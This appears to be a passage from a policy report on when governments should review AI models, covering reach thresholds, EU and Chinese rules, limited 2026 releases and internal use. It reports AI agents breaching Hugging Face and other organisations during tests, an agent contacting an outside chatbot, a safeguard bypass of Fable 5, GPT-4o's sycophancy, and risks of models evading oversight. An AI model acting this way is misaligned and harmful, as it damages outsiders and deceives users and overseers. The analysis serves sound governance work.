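| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.005% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 100 million | 100 | 10 | About 40% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 100 | Over 99% |

On these figures, a threshold of 500 million users would be far too high to guard against grave misuse, because the chance of a successful attack would already be about 92% when the model reached that many users.

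The calculation also treats users as a random sample of the public. That is too optimistic for a model with a known dangerous ability, because someone planning an attack will look for the model that helps most. If ten of a hacking model's first 10,000 customers are criminals, the release could do serious harm despite its small number of users. Vetting customers would help more than limiting their number.

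A model acting on its own can cause harm even if it has no users. Wide use adds to this danger, since each running copy is another that could go wrong, but a reach trigger would not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach.

Reach is therefore most useful as a trigger for everyday harm, and the earlier rule of thumb (*p* × *D* > *c*) gives a rough threshold. Suppose one release in ten has a fault that review would catch, the fault seriously harms one user in a million, and each case does $1 million of damage. Review then averts an average of 10 cents of harm per user, so a review that costs $5 million in staff time is worthwhile above 50 million users.

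However, *c* also includes the cost to users of waiting, which grows with reach. If waiting a month for the new model costs each user more than 10 cents, the review isn't worthwhile however many people the release reaches. That cost is probably small for a minor update to a product people already have, but it could be large for a much better medical assistant.

### Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats reach as one ground for extra duties, though in a weaker form than the compute presumption in Article 51. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII, one of which is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Commission must presume such an impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Another criterion is the number of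 registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes an overall assessment that also considers factors such as the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, so reaching 10,000 business users doesn't automatically classify a model. The Commission says it can begin that assessment itself or after an alert from its scientific panel, and can update the criteria without a new statute. Designation brings the same duties as the compute presumption, so the provider still doesn't need approval to release the model.

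The business threshold is a poor measure of how many people a model affects. If 2,000 companies each build an application on the same model, and each application has 50,000 users, the model reaches 100 million people but falls well short of the threshold, whereas a model used by 10,000 self-employed consultants meets it.

It is also unclear whether reach alone would be enough. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the provider of a widely used model with modest capabilities could argue that the model poses no such risk. Recital 111 supports the opposite reading, because it treats significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override an article. Röttger and colleagues think the law allows reach to be considered, though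 they propose it as one criterion among others.

They also ask whether the resulting duties would reduce the harms that come from reach. The draft code of practice they examined singled out four risks, all from frontier capabilities, and treated risks to democracy and non-discrimination as secondary. Some duties, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, do nothing about political bias. Others are general enough to help, since a provider could include bias tests in the risk report it already has to write. Pre-release review would have the same problem. An intelligence agency that looks for hacking and weapons skills could spend 30 days examining a chatbot with a billion users and never check whether it gives dangerous advice to depressed teenagers.

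### The Digital Services Act's 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, has a much firmer reach trigger. It applies its strictest duties to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It does so because, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), the platforms with the widest reach have the most potential for impact.

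The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive the designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI must now assess systemic risks, such as harm to minors, mental health and elections, and take steps to reduce them. It must also hire an outside auditor every year and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue.

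One of these duties comes fairly close to pre-release review. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a designated provider to assess the risks at least once a year and before it deploys any function likely to have a critical impact on them. But the provider carries out the assessment itself, so on the earlier ladder of duties this counts as self-assessment with an outside audit afterwards.

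A trigger based on reach takes effect slowly. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the six months to 31 March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold, but the new duties apply only from January 2027. If review began nine months after the count, several generations of models would be released without it.

The count can also determine whether a service close to the threshold of 45 million is designated. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day, estimated its average at 46.6 million, so an error of 4% could have changed the result. The Commission can revoke a designation only after the service has stayed below the threshold for a full year.

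It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that search users are only part of ChatGPT's audience and that many conversations involve no web search. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine. A law written for AI products could avoid this problem by counting everyone who uses the service.

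### China's filing rules

China's main filing rule depends on the kind of audience a service has and sets no minimum number of users. Article 17 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* suggests regulators may look at services where people express themselves publicly, such as forums, blogs and chat rooms.

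A company knows before launch whether it will offer a service to the public, so it doesn't need to forecast its audience. But a phrase like "social mobilization" is broad enough that it can cover almost any public chatbot.

China added a numerical trigger on 15 July 2026, when new rules took effect for services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a provider must assess the service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, notes that a provider must also reassess the service if new technology significantly changes it.

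The second assessment uses evidence that didn't exist at launch, including how many people use the service, for how long and at what ages. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before listing it, which gives the rule some force against small companies that regulators might overlook. But the provider assesses itself, and Latham & Watkins describe no duty for a provider that reaches the threshold to stop accepting users until an official approves its report. The fines are small, at most about $15,000 in serious cases where nobody's life or health is at risk, although regulators can also order a provider to stop the service.

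### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Among other changes, the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this had probably weakened the main signal, which had been keeping the sycophancy in check.

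A trigger on new capability probably would not have covered this update, because the update gave the model no dangerous new skill. Nor would a compute trigger that applied only to new training runs. A reach trigger could have covered it, but only if it applied to significant updates to products already above the threshold. A single review when the product first reached a certain size would have come too early. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and one team could have reviewed them all at 30 days each.

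It is less certain that reviewers would have stopped the update. It had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Outside reviewers using the same tests would probably have approved it too, unless they gave more weight to the testers' unease.

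OpenAI withdrew the faulty version within days, which is an argument against long reviews, since a 30-day review would have delayed each good update by a month. But at this scale, a fault that seriously harmed one user in a million could have affected as many as 500 people in those few days.

### Reach is unknown before release

One objection to a reach trigger is that nobody can know before release how many people will use a model, but this is mainly a problem for new companies. When an established developer replaces the model in an existing product, last month's user count is a good forecast. A start-up may honestly expect 50,000 users and get 50 million. It also has a reason to give a low forecast if a high one would mean waiting for review.

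A cap on access would replace the forecast of demand with a limit that officials can check. The developer could release the model to, say, 1 million users without review, but would need a review before lifting the cap. A product that few people wanted would never need review.

The timing would still be difficult for a fast-growing company. If its users doubled every week, it would have to apply at about 50,000 users for a 30-day review to finish by the time it reached 1 million. If it applied later, it would have to turn customers away, perhaps while a larger competitor with an approved model accepted them. The law could reduce this problem by letting companies apply at any time.

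A cap also protects less against grave misuse than against everyday harm. On the earlier figures, a cap of 1 million users would reduce the chance of a successful attack from near certainty to 0.5%, but only if attackers were no more likely than anyone else to be among the first million users. For a model that could help kill thousands of people, even 0.5% might be too high a risk to accept without review.

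### Users who come through other companies

Many people use a model through another company's product. If that product has a million users, the model's developer may still see only one API customer. Röttger and colleagues think that API figures can therefore substantially underestimate reach, by an amount that is hard to determine.

Röttger and colleagues propose that every company offering a model to users, including cloud providers and companies that run someone else's model, should report monthly user figures. Officials would add up the figures for each model. Registered users would count only if they had sent more than a set number of requests that month. For services without registration, officials would count internet addresses. Some people would be counted twice because they used the same model through two products, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to make little difference.

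Companies with few users would not have to report. Röttger and colleagues suggest a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. They suggest a much higher threshold, in the millions, for treating a model's reach as a source of systemic risk. Nobody yet has the data to choose exact figures, so they would start the reporting several months before the thresholds took effect.

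Downloads, search volumes and press coverage are easier to track, but they indicate a model's popularity, not how many Europeans used it last month. Surveys don't work well either, because people usually know that they use ChatGPT but not which model or version answers them.

Their count treats each model separately, so a developer could stay below the threshold by splitting its users among several versions. If OpenAI divided its 159.1 million European search users equally among four versions, and each person used only one, every version would have fewer than 40 million users, below a threshold of 45 million. Counting closely related versions together would fix this, but the law would then have to define "closely related".

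Röttger and colleagues also leave out people who run a model on their own computers, because there are too few of them to affect a total in the millions. That is reasonable for bias, but for grave misuse it leaves out some of the most worrying users, who may choose to run a model privately because nobody can watch them.

Officials would receive even a perfect monthly count only after people had started using the model. For review to come first, the developer would have to pass the cap on to its customers by contract. For example, it could allow each application up to 100,000 users and require its owner to ask before exceeding that. A developer that sells API access already knows its direct customers, but it would depend on them for honest figures about their own users.

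### Popularity as a reason for review

A reach trigger can look like a penalty for success. A company that attracts users with a good product has to wait for permission to improve it, while a competitor with an unpopular but more dangerous model can change it at any time. Delay can also make users less safe by keeping them on the old version when the new one is safer.

Supporters of a reach trigger reply that a fault in a popular product harms more people, and that its maker can usually afford the review. Some makers may not be able to, since a free application can gain tens of millions of users before it earns much.

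Popular but harmless products are a harder problem. A translation tool with 100 million users would meet most reach triggers, although its errors may rarely hurt anyone. Röttger and colleagues warn that a criterion based only on reach could spread the burden to more providers and draw attention away from frontier risks. Such a criterion would also require officials who understand discrimination and public debate, as well as officials who understand weapons and computer security. For widely used products, a short review focused on everyday harm would make more sense than the full national security examination.

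### Context of use

*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares a heavy pickup truck driven slowly by careful drivers with a small car driven at 90 miles an hour by inexperienced teenagers. The small car is more dangerous because of how the teenagers drive it. Frazier and Reddie direct this argument at compute thresholds, but it also applies to user numbers.

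Suppose 5,000 doctors use a model to help with diagnosis, and each treats 2,000 patients a year. The model has 5,000 users but could affect 10 million patients a year. Röttger and colleagues would not count the patients, because they define reach as direct interaction with a model. They have good reason to, since almost everyone online sees something that AI has produced or selected, and counting them all would make reach meaningless. Their study also excludes the use of models in critical settings such as hospitals and infrastructure.

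Frazier and Reddie would look at whether a model's training data suits its intended use. A model trained mostly on English-language records from North American hospitals may perform poorly in rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, and they argue that fine-tuning can only partly correct this. They propose ratings, like the age ratings on video games, that tell customers which uses a model suits. An industry body or the federal testing centre could issue the ratings, and audits would check them. They would keep compute thresholds in a smaller role, as a reason to look more closely at the data and the intended use.

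The context in which a model is used is a better guide than user numbers to how much harm a mistake will do. But context is harder to use as a trigger for pre-release review of a general-purpose model, because the developer can't list everything that customers will do with it. A hospital that plans to use the model for diagnosis can describe that use precisely, so a duty to seek review fits the hospital better than the developer. Other parts of the EU's AI Act already base duties on how a system is used, in areas such as hiring and lending.

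Lawmakers can also vary the user threshold by context. China's companion rules require a new assessment at 100,000 monthly users, while the Digital Services Act's threshold is 450 times higher. The two duties differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but a lower threshold is reasonable for a product that lonely or distressed people may rely on every day. If a companion application seriously harms one user in 10,000, it will harm about ten people by the time it has 100,000 users. A translation tool that seriously harms one user in ten million would need 100 million users to harm as many.

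## Limited and staged release: a substitute for review or a reason for it

A developer that gives a model to 50 chosen companies will stay below almost any threshold based on the number of users. Anthropic and OpenAI both released their strongest models to small groups in 2026, and people disagree about whether such releases need review.

Some would exempt limited releases from review, or review them only lightly, because they see the access limits as the safeguard. They argue that the developer knows each customer, can monitor what they do and can cut them off. Defenders also get time to repair their software before attackers have a comparable model, and their experience shows how the model behaves in real work. Those who want review before a limited release reply that a developer's strongest and least restricted model goes into use before anyone independent has examined it, and that a private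 company decides whose systems to protect. Executive Order 14409 is closer to this second view, because its voluntary 30-day examination comes before release to trusted partners.

### The releases of 2026

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April through Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to the model for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) listed Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the partners, and reported that roughly 40 more organisations would get access. On 2 June Anthropic expanded the programme from about 50 partners to about 200, adding organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

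Anthropic made both decisions. It looked for organisations whose code many others depend on and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity.

It is unclear what the government examined before the April release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions nearly two years of work with US agencies on pre-deployment testing but does not say whether this included Mythos Preview. Anthropic also consulted the government for several weeks before the June expansion, but it did not describe that work as a test of the model.

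Some observers suspected that the limited release was a marketing strategy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares it with OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, a text generator whose dangers turned out to be manageable. The flaws that partners found suggest that the concern was more serious this time, although the count of those flaws comes from Anthropic.

#### The export-control order

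On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

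Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the Glasswing partners who had access to Mythos 5.

Accounts of the bypass differ. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique had produced only routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. No other agencies reviewed the order before Commerce issued it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler,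 the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the law required no such review.

On 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to its letter, after evaluating the risk of diversion, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards.

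The version with fewer safeguards came back five days before the version built for the public. For at least those five days, officials apparently accepted limiting access to a short list of customers as a substitute for safeguards.

#### GPT-5.6

The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company. On 26 June OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The companies were American, but their employees abroad could use the models, as The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reported. Two weeks earlier, Commerce had barred even Anthropic's foreign employees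 from using the company's models.

OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the preview began. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the models before the public launch on 9 July, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted".

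OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't object to the testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

#### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It slowed the model's development and tested it further, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

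OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but initially limit its use for advanced security work to a small group of testers. Users of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders, would get those functions next. Anthropic, by contrast, had restricted access to the whole of Mythos Preview.

OpenAI chose these steps itself. Altman said in September that the company had submitted Astra for the government's review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The British institute also tested Astra. But neither the administration nor the developer has to publish the results of the American review, so outsiders can't tell whether officials examined Astra with its advanced functions switched on.

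### What limited access does to each trigger

A developer trigger works the same way for a limited release, because a company's revenue and research budget hardly depend on which customers get one model. Training compute is also the same whether 50 people use the model or 50 million.

Limited access doesn't affect a capability trigger either, as long as officials test the model without its safeguards. If they tested each product as sold, Mythos 5 would be more likely than Fable 5 to require review, even though far fewer people could use it.

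A reach trigger may not work at all. Glasswing's 200 organisations are 2% of the 10,000 business users that create a presumption of high market impact under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which would exceed almost any threshold. A law that relied on reach alone would have required review of Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, but not of the version given to Glasswing's organisations, which lacked them.

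Whichever trigger applies, a developer can still postpone the review if the law doesn't count a preview as a release.

### What counts as release

The order against Anthropic depended on an unusual definition of release. The Commerce Department treated use of a model over the internet as a "release" of the model itself, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

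Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is also sceptical of the order, because users get answers to their prompts but never see the model's weights or design. Commerce could reply that someone with enough answers can distil a copy of the model. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where export law does not treat handing over a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct it. An Anthropic customer has challenged the order in court.

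Export law is mainly about the transfer of technology, so this dispute makes sense there. A law on pre-release review should be about use, because a criminal can use a model to attack a power company without having its weights. The law could define release as the moment when anyone outside the developer can use the model for their own purposes.

The definition would need an exception for outsiders whom the developer asks to look for faults, since their work is part of the evidence for a review. Developers could abuse the exception by calling their first customers testers. OpenAI, for example, calls the first users of Astra's advanced functions "alpha testers", although they would use those functions for real security work. To limit abuse, the law could require a written test plan, a report to officials and an end date.

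#### Partners' employees and customers

A count of partners, like the EU's count of business users, is a poor measure of how many people can use a model, so a law that caps the size of previews should count individual accounts.

A partner's customers should count toward a release's reach if they can send the model their own requests. This could matter for GPT-5.6, because NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* reports that one route to the preview was Amazon's Bedrock, a platform through which businesses use AI models. If a cloud company could pass access on to its own customers, a list of 20 partners would be a poor measure of the release's reach.

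Many Glasswing partners, by contrast, use the model to repair software that they supply to others. Their customers receive a safer product but cannot use the model, so there is no reason to count them as users. The clients of a security company that scans code for them are harder to classify, because a client might upload a competitor's stolen code and ask for its weaknesses. It would be safer to count these clients as users.

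### A new review at each widening

OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.6 from about 20 companies to the public in 13 days. Just before the public launch, it opened the preview to users worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. A new 30-day review at each of those two steps would have added 60 days, although the models' capabilities presumably changed little during that time. A wider release mainly changes who can use the model, so officials should concentrate on how the developer vets and monitors its users.

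Suppose a developer plans to release a model to 50 organisations, then to 200, 2,000 and 20,000, and finally to the public. A full review takes 30 days, and a check of the access controls takes five.

| Rule | Total days of review | Organisations with access before any full review |
|---|---|---|
| Full review before public release only | 30 | 20,000 |
| Full review before the first partner only | 30 | None |
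| Full review before the first partner and before public release | 60 | None |
| The same, with a check of access controls at each step between | 75 | None |
| Full review at every step | 150 | None |

A single review before the first partner gets access takes few resources, but it comes too early to judge the safeguards for public release, which may not exist yet. On 2 June, a week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for general access to a model like Mythos.

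The review for public release can take place during the preview, while partners are already using the model. It then delays the public launch only if it takes longer than the preview. A 30-day review of GPT-5.6 that started on the first day of the preview would have delayed the public launch by 17 days.

A full review before the first partner gets access is harder to justify, because it delays the people who would repair the software. Glasswing's first partners found their 10,000 flaws in about eight weeks, and a 30-day wait is more than half as long. Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months, so a month's delay would take up between a twelfth and a sixth of the defenders' head start. A reasonable compromise would be a one- to two-week review before the first partner gets access, covering the model's most dangerous abilities and the security of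 the access arrangements. The full review could follow during the preview.

#### Previews that never end

The number of organisations in Glasswing quadrupled in 56 days. If it had kept growing at that pace after 2 June, it would have passed 200,000 in March 2027. This is an extrapolation, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need access to the most advanced cyber tools. A developer could call a release on that scale a preview and never submit the model for the review that a public release requires.

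The cap on access discussed earlier would help here if the law added a time limit. A preview could then run until it reached, say, 10,000 accounts or 90 days, after which the developer would have to stop adding users until the model passed a full review. The developer should be able to keep serving existing partners in the meantime. Otherwise a water company could lose a tool it relies on because reviewers had a backlog.

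### Changed safeguards and updated models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show that a developer can change a product considerably while keeping the same model. If a law required review only for new models, a company could get approval for a version with strong safeguards and then remove them without another review. Loosening a safeguard should therefore count as a new release.

Developers should be free to tighten safeguards immediately, and officials can test the changes after they are installed. Anthropic built and installed its new filter in less than three weeks. A mandatory 30-day review would have forced it either to keep Fable 5 offline for longer or to run it with the known weakness.

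Many changes tighten one safeguard and loosen another. Anthropic's new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and the company intends to refine it. Each refinement could let a few harmful requests through. Officials could limit how far the safeguards may weaken, measured on a fixed collection of attempts to defeat them. In OpenAI's own tests of this kind, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A developer whose reviewed version refused 91.5% might, for example, make changes freely as long as the rate stayed above 90%. As with screening tests, officials would have to keep some of the requests secret.

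Further training is different because it can give the model new abilities. A short capability test would show whether the updated model needs another full review.

### What partner use can and cannot reveal

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the preview was meant to show whether legitimate users could still do normal work despite the safeguards. Partners can test this well because they bring real code and real deadlines. Outside companies can also find weaknesses that a developer's own testers missed. Despite thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had not blocked the technique described in Amazon's report, though Anthropic considers the technique minor.

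A preview is much less useful for finding rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 100,000 and 20,000 people at the partner companies use the model, there is an 82% chance that none of them will encounter it.

Officials learn even less about deliberate misuse from a limited preview, because the developer has chosen partners who are unlikely to attempt any. Partners also use the model for a narrow range of tasks, and engineers who use it to scan code won't notice that it can help someone make a pathogen. Government reviewers or hired experts have to test for that directly, however long the preview lasts.

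Partners may also hesitate to report the weaknesses they find. After officials learned of Amazon's bypass, Glasswing's partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks or more. The next company that finds a weakness therefore has a reason to tell only the developer, or nobody. A law could encourage reports by protecting partners' access while officials investigate, unless the danger is immediate.

### Who gets protected

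Review would not remove the objection that developers choose whom to protect. Critics also objected when the government approved the customers for GPT-5.6. In The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026), John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, warned that a few people would control a powerful technology without democratic accountability. De Mooy notes that the criteria for choosing the approved organisations remain unpublished.

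Anthropic sensibly starts with widely used software, because a fix by one supplier protects all its customers. This does less for a regional hospital that runs its own unusual system. Published criteria and a way to apply would help such organisations, whether the developer or the government decides who gets access.

### Theft

Glasswing's partners use the model on servers they don't control, so a careless partner can't leak the weights. A thief could still take over a partner's account and use a model with few safeguards. If each partner had a 1% chance of such a break-in each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. The developer could close the account once it noticed, but the thief might already have used the model to plan an attack or collected enough answers to train a smaller model.

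The partners' findings are also worth stealing, because a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software would help even an attacker without access to the model. Anthropic says that the bottleneck in cybersecurity is now verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws, so many of the 10,000 were probably still unrepaired in June. Anthropic currently sets its partners' security requirements itself. A short review before the preview should check whether those requirements cover the findings as well as the accounts.

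## Use inside the company: whether review should wait for release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. A law that required review only before release would not have limited what the company did with the model in those seven months. If OpenAI had kept GPT-4 for its own use, the law would never have applied. Any trigger, even one that officials could apply much earlier, leaves this gap if it requires review only before release.

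METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, argues in *AI Models Can Be Dangerous Before Public Deployment* (2025) that a powerful model can endanger people other than its customers while it is still in the developer's hands. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended. Testing before sale suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the customer. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues make a similar case in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside AI companies, and worry most about systems that help to build their own successors.

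### Theft, unsupervised action and AI-driven research

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model outside the developer's monitoring and account controls. Review at release or before internal use comes too late to prevent this, because the weights are already on the developer's servers during training. Reviewers should therefore check a developer's security before the main training run. Anthropic has postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, partly to protect the weights better, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

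A model that works unsupervised on a company's own code and servers can do more damage than one that answers questions in a chat window. Human supervision may also be getting weaker. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP, "As the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them."

AI-driven research could make both problems worse. If a model with a hidden flaw writes the training code for its successor, it may pass the flaw on, and employees who rely on AI to check the work may miss it. Faster research would also leave less time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when a much stronger version arrives. These risks are still largely forecasts, whereas models have already acted against outsiders without permission.

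### The testing and training incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company did not establish that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

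On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three organisations during security tests dating back to April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot during a training run, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026).

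The incidents disrupted the companies' own work. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. After the September incident, it said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

These cases are good evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its release, but the harm was far smaller than the catastrophes most of the bills aim to prevent. Baker Botts noted in November that no incident disclosed by a leading laboratory had caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths.

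The incidents are weaker evidence for review before internal use, because most of the breaches happened during tests and reviewers would have to run similar ones. The British institute's July evaluations also led to unauthorised actions. Mandatory review would increase the amount of dangerous testing, so it should come with safety standards that bind everyone who tests these models, including the government.

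A review before release probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved, alongside unreleased ones. The government had tested the GPT-5.6 models before their public launch on 9 July, and the attack began two days after the launch.

### What existing law requires

California's SB 53 already covers internal use. A large frontier developer must explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model will get round human oversight. It must review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, unless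 it sets another reasonable schedule.

This is self-assessment with some reporting on the earlier ladder of duties. No official has to approve the internal use of a model, and a quarterly summary could arrive after a model had been in use for 12 weeks. As enacted, SB 53 treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A developer might therefore not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, unless the incident met another part of the definition, such as the one on models that deceive their developers.

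Federal proposals differ in how far they cover internal use. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have made frameworks cover internal and external deployment decisions, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. ArcaMax reported that the frameworks would also have had to address the risk of a model circumventing oversight. The House text of the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control. Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, by contrast, MeriTalk explains that developers would give the NSA access before a model's initial release, so a model that stayed inside the company might never reach the agency.

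The draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in October would make it hard for officials to stop internal use. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and CNA reported that the draft would bar every other agency from suspending development, deployment or internal use. The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These limits would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but officials could rarely prove such a risk from a model that no outsider had examined.

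### The SAFE AI Act draft

The SAFE AI Act would go further than any of these. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December (Targeted News Service). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

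The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities, or how much the company puts into developing them, and could require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Such limits could apply even if every model passed its tests.

The bill's sponsors give different reasons for it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs points to models that break out of tests and hack other companies, which supports a check before release. Maloy says developers should show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use", which supports review at release.

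Which models the bill covers matters as much as the powers it gives the Secretary. Jacobs' announcement applies the bill to "frontier" models, but neither it nor Hashim and colleagues' article gives a threshold. The article describes the Secretary's ordinary power as one to block release, so it is unclear whether the Secretary could forbid internal use without an emergency order.

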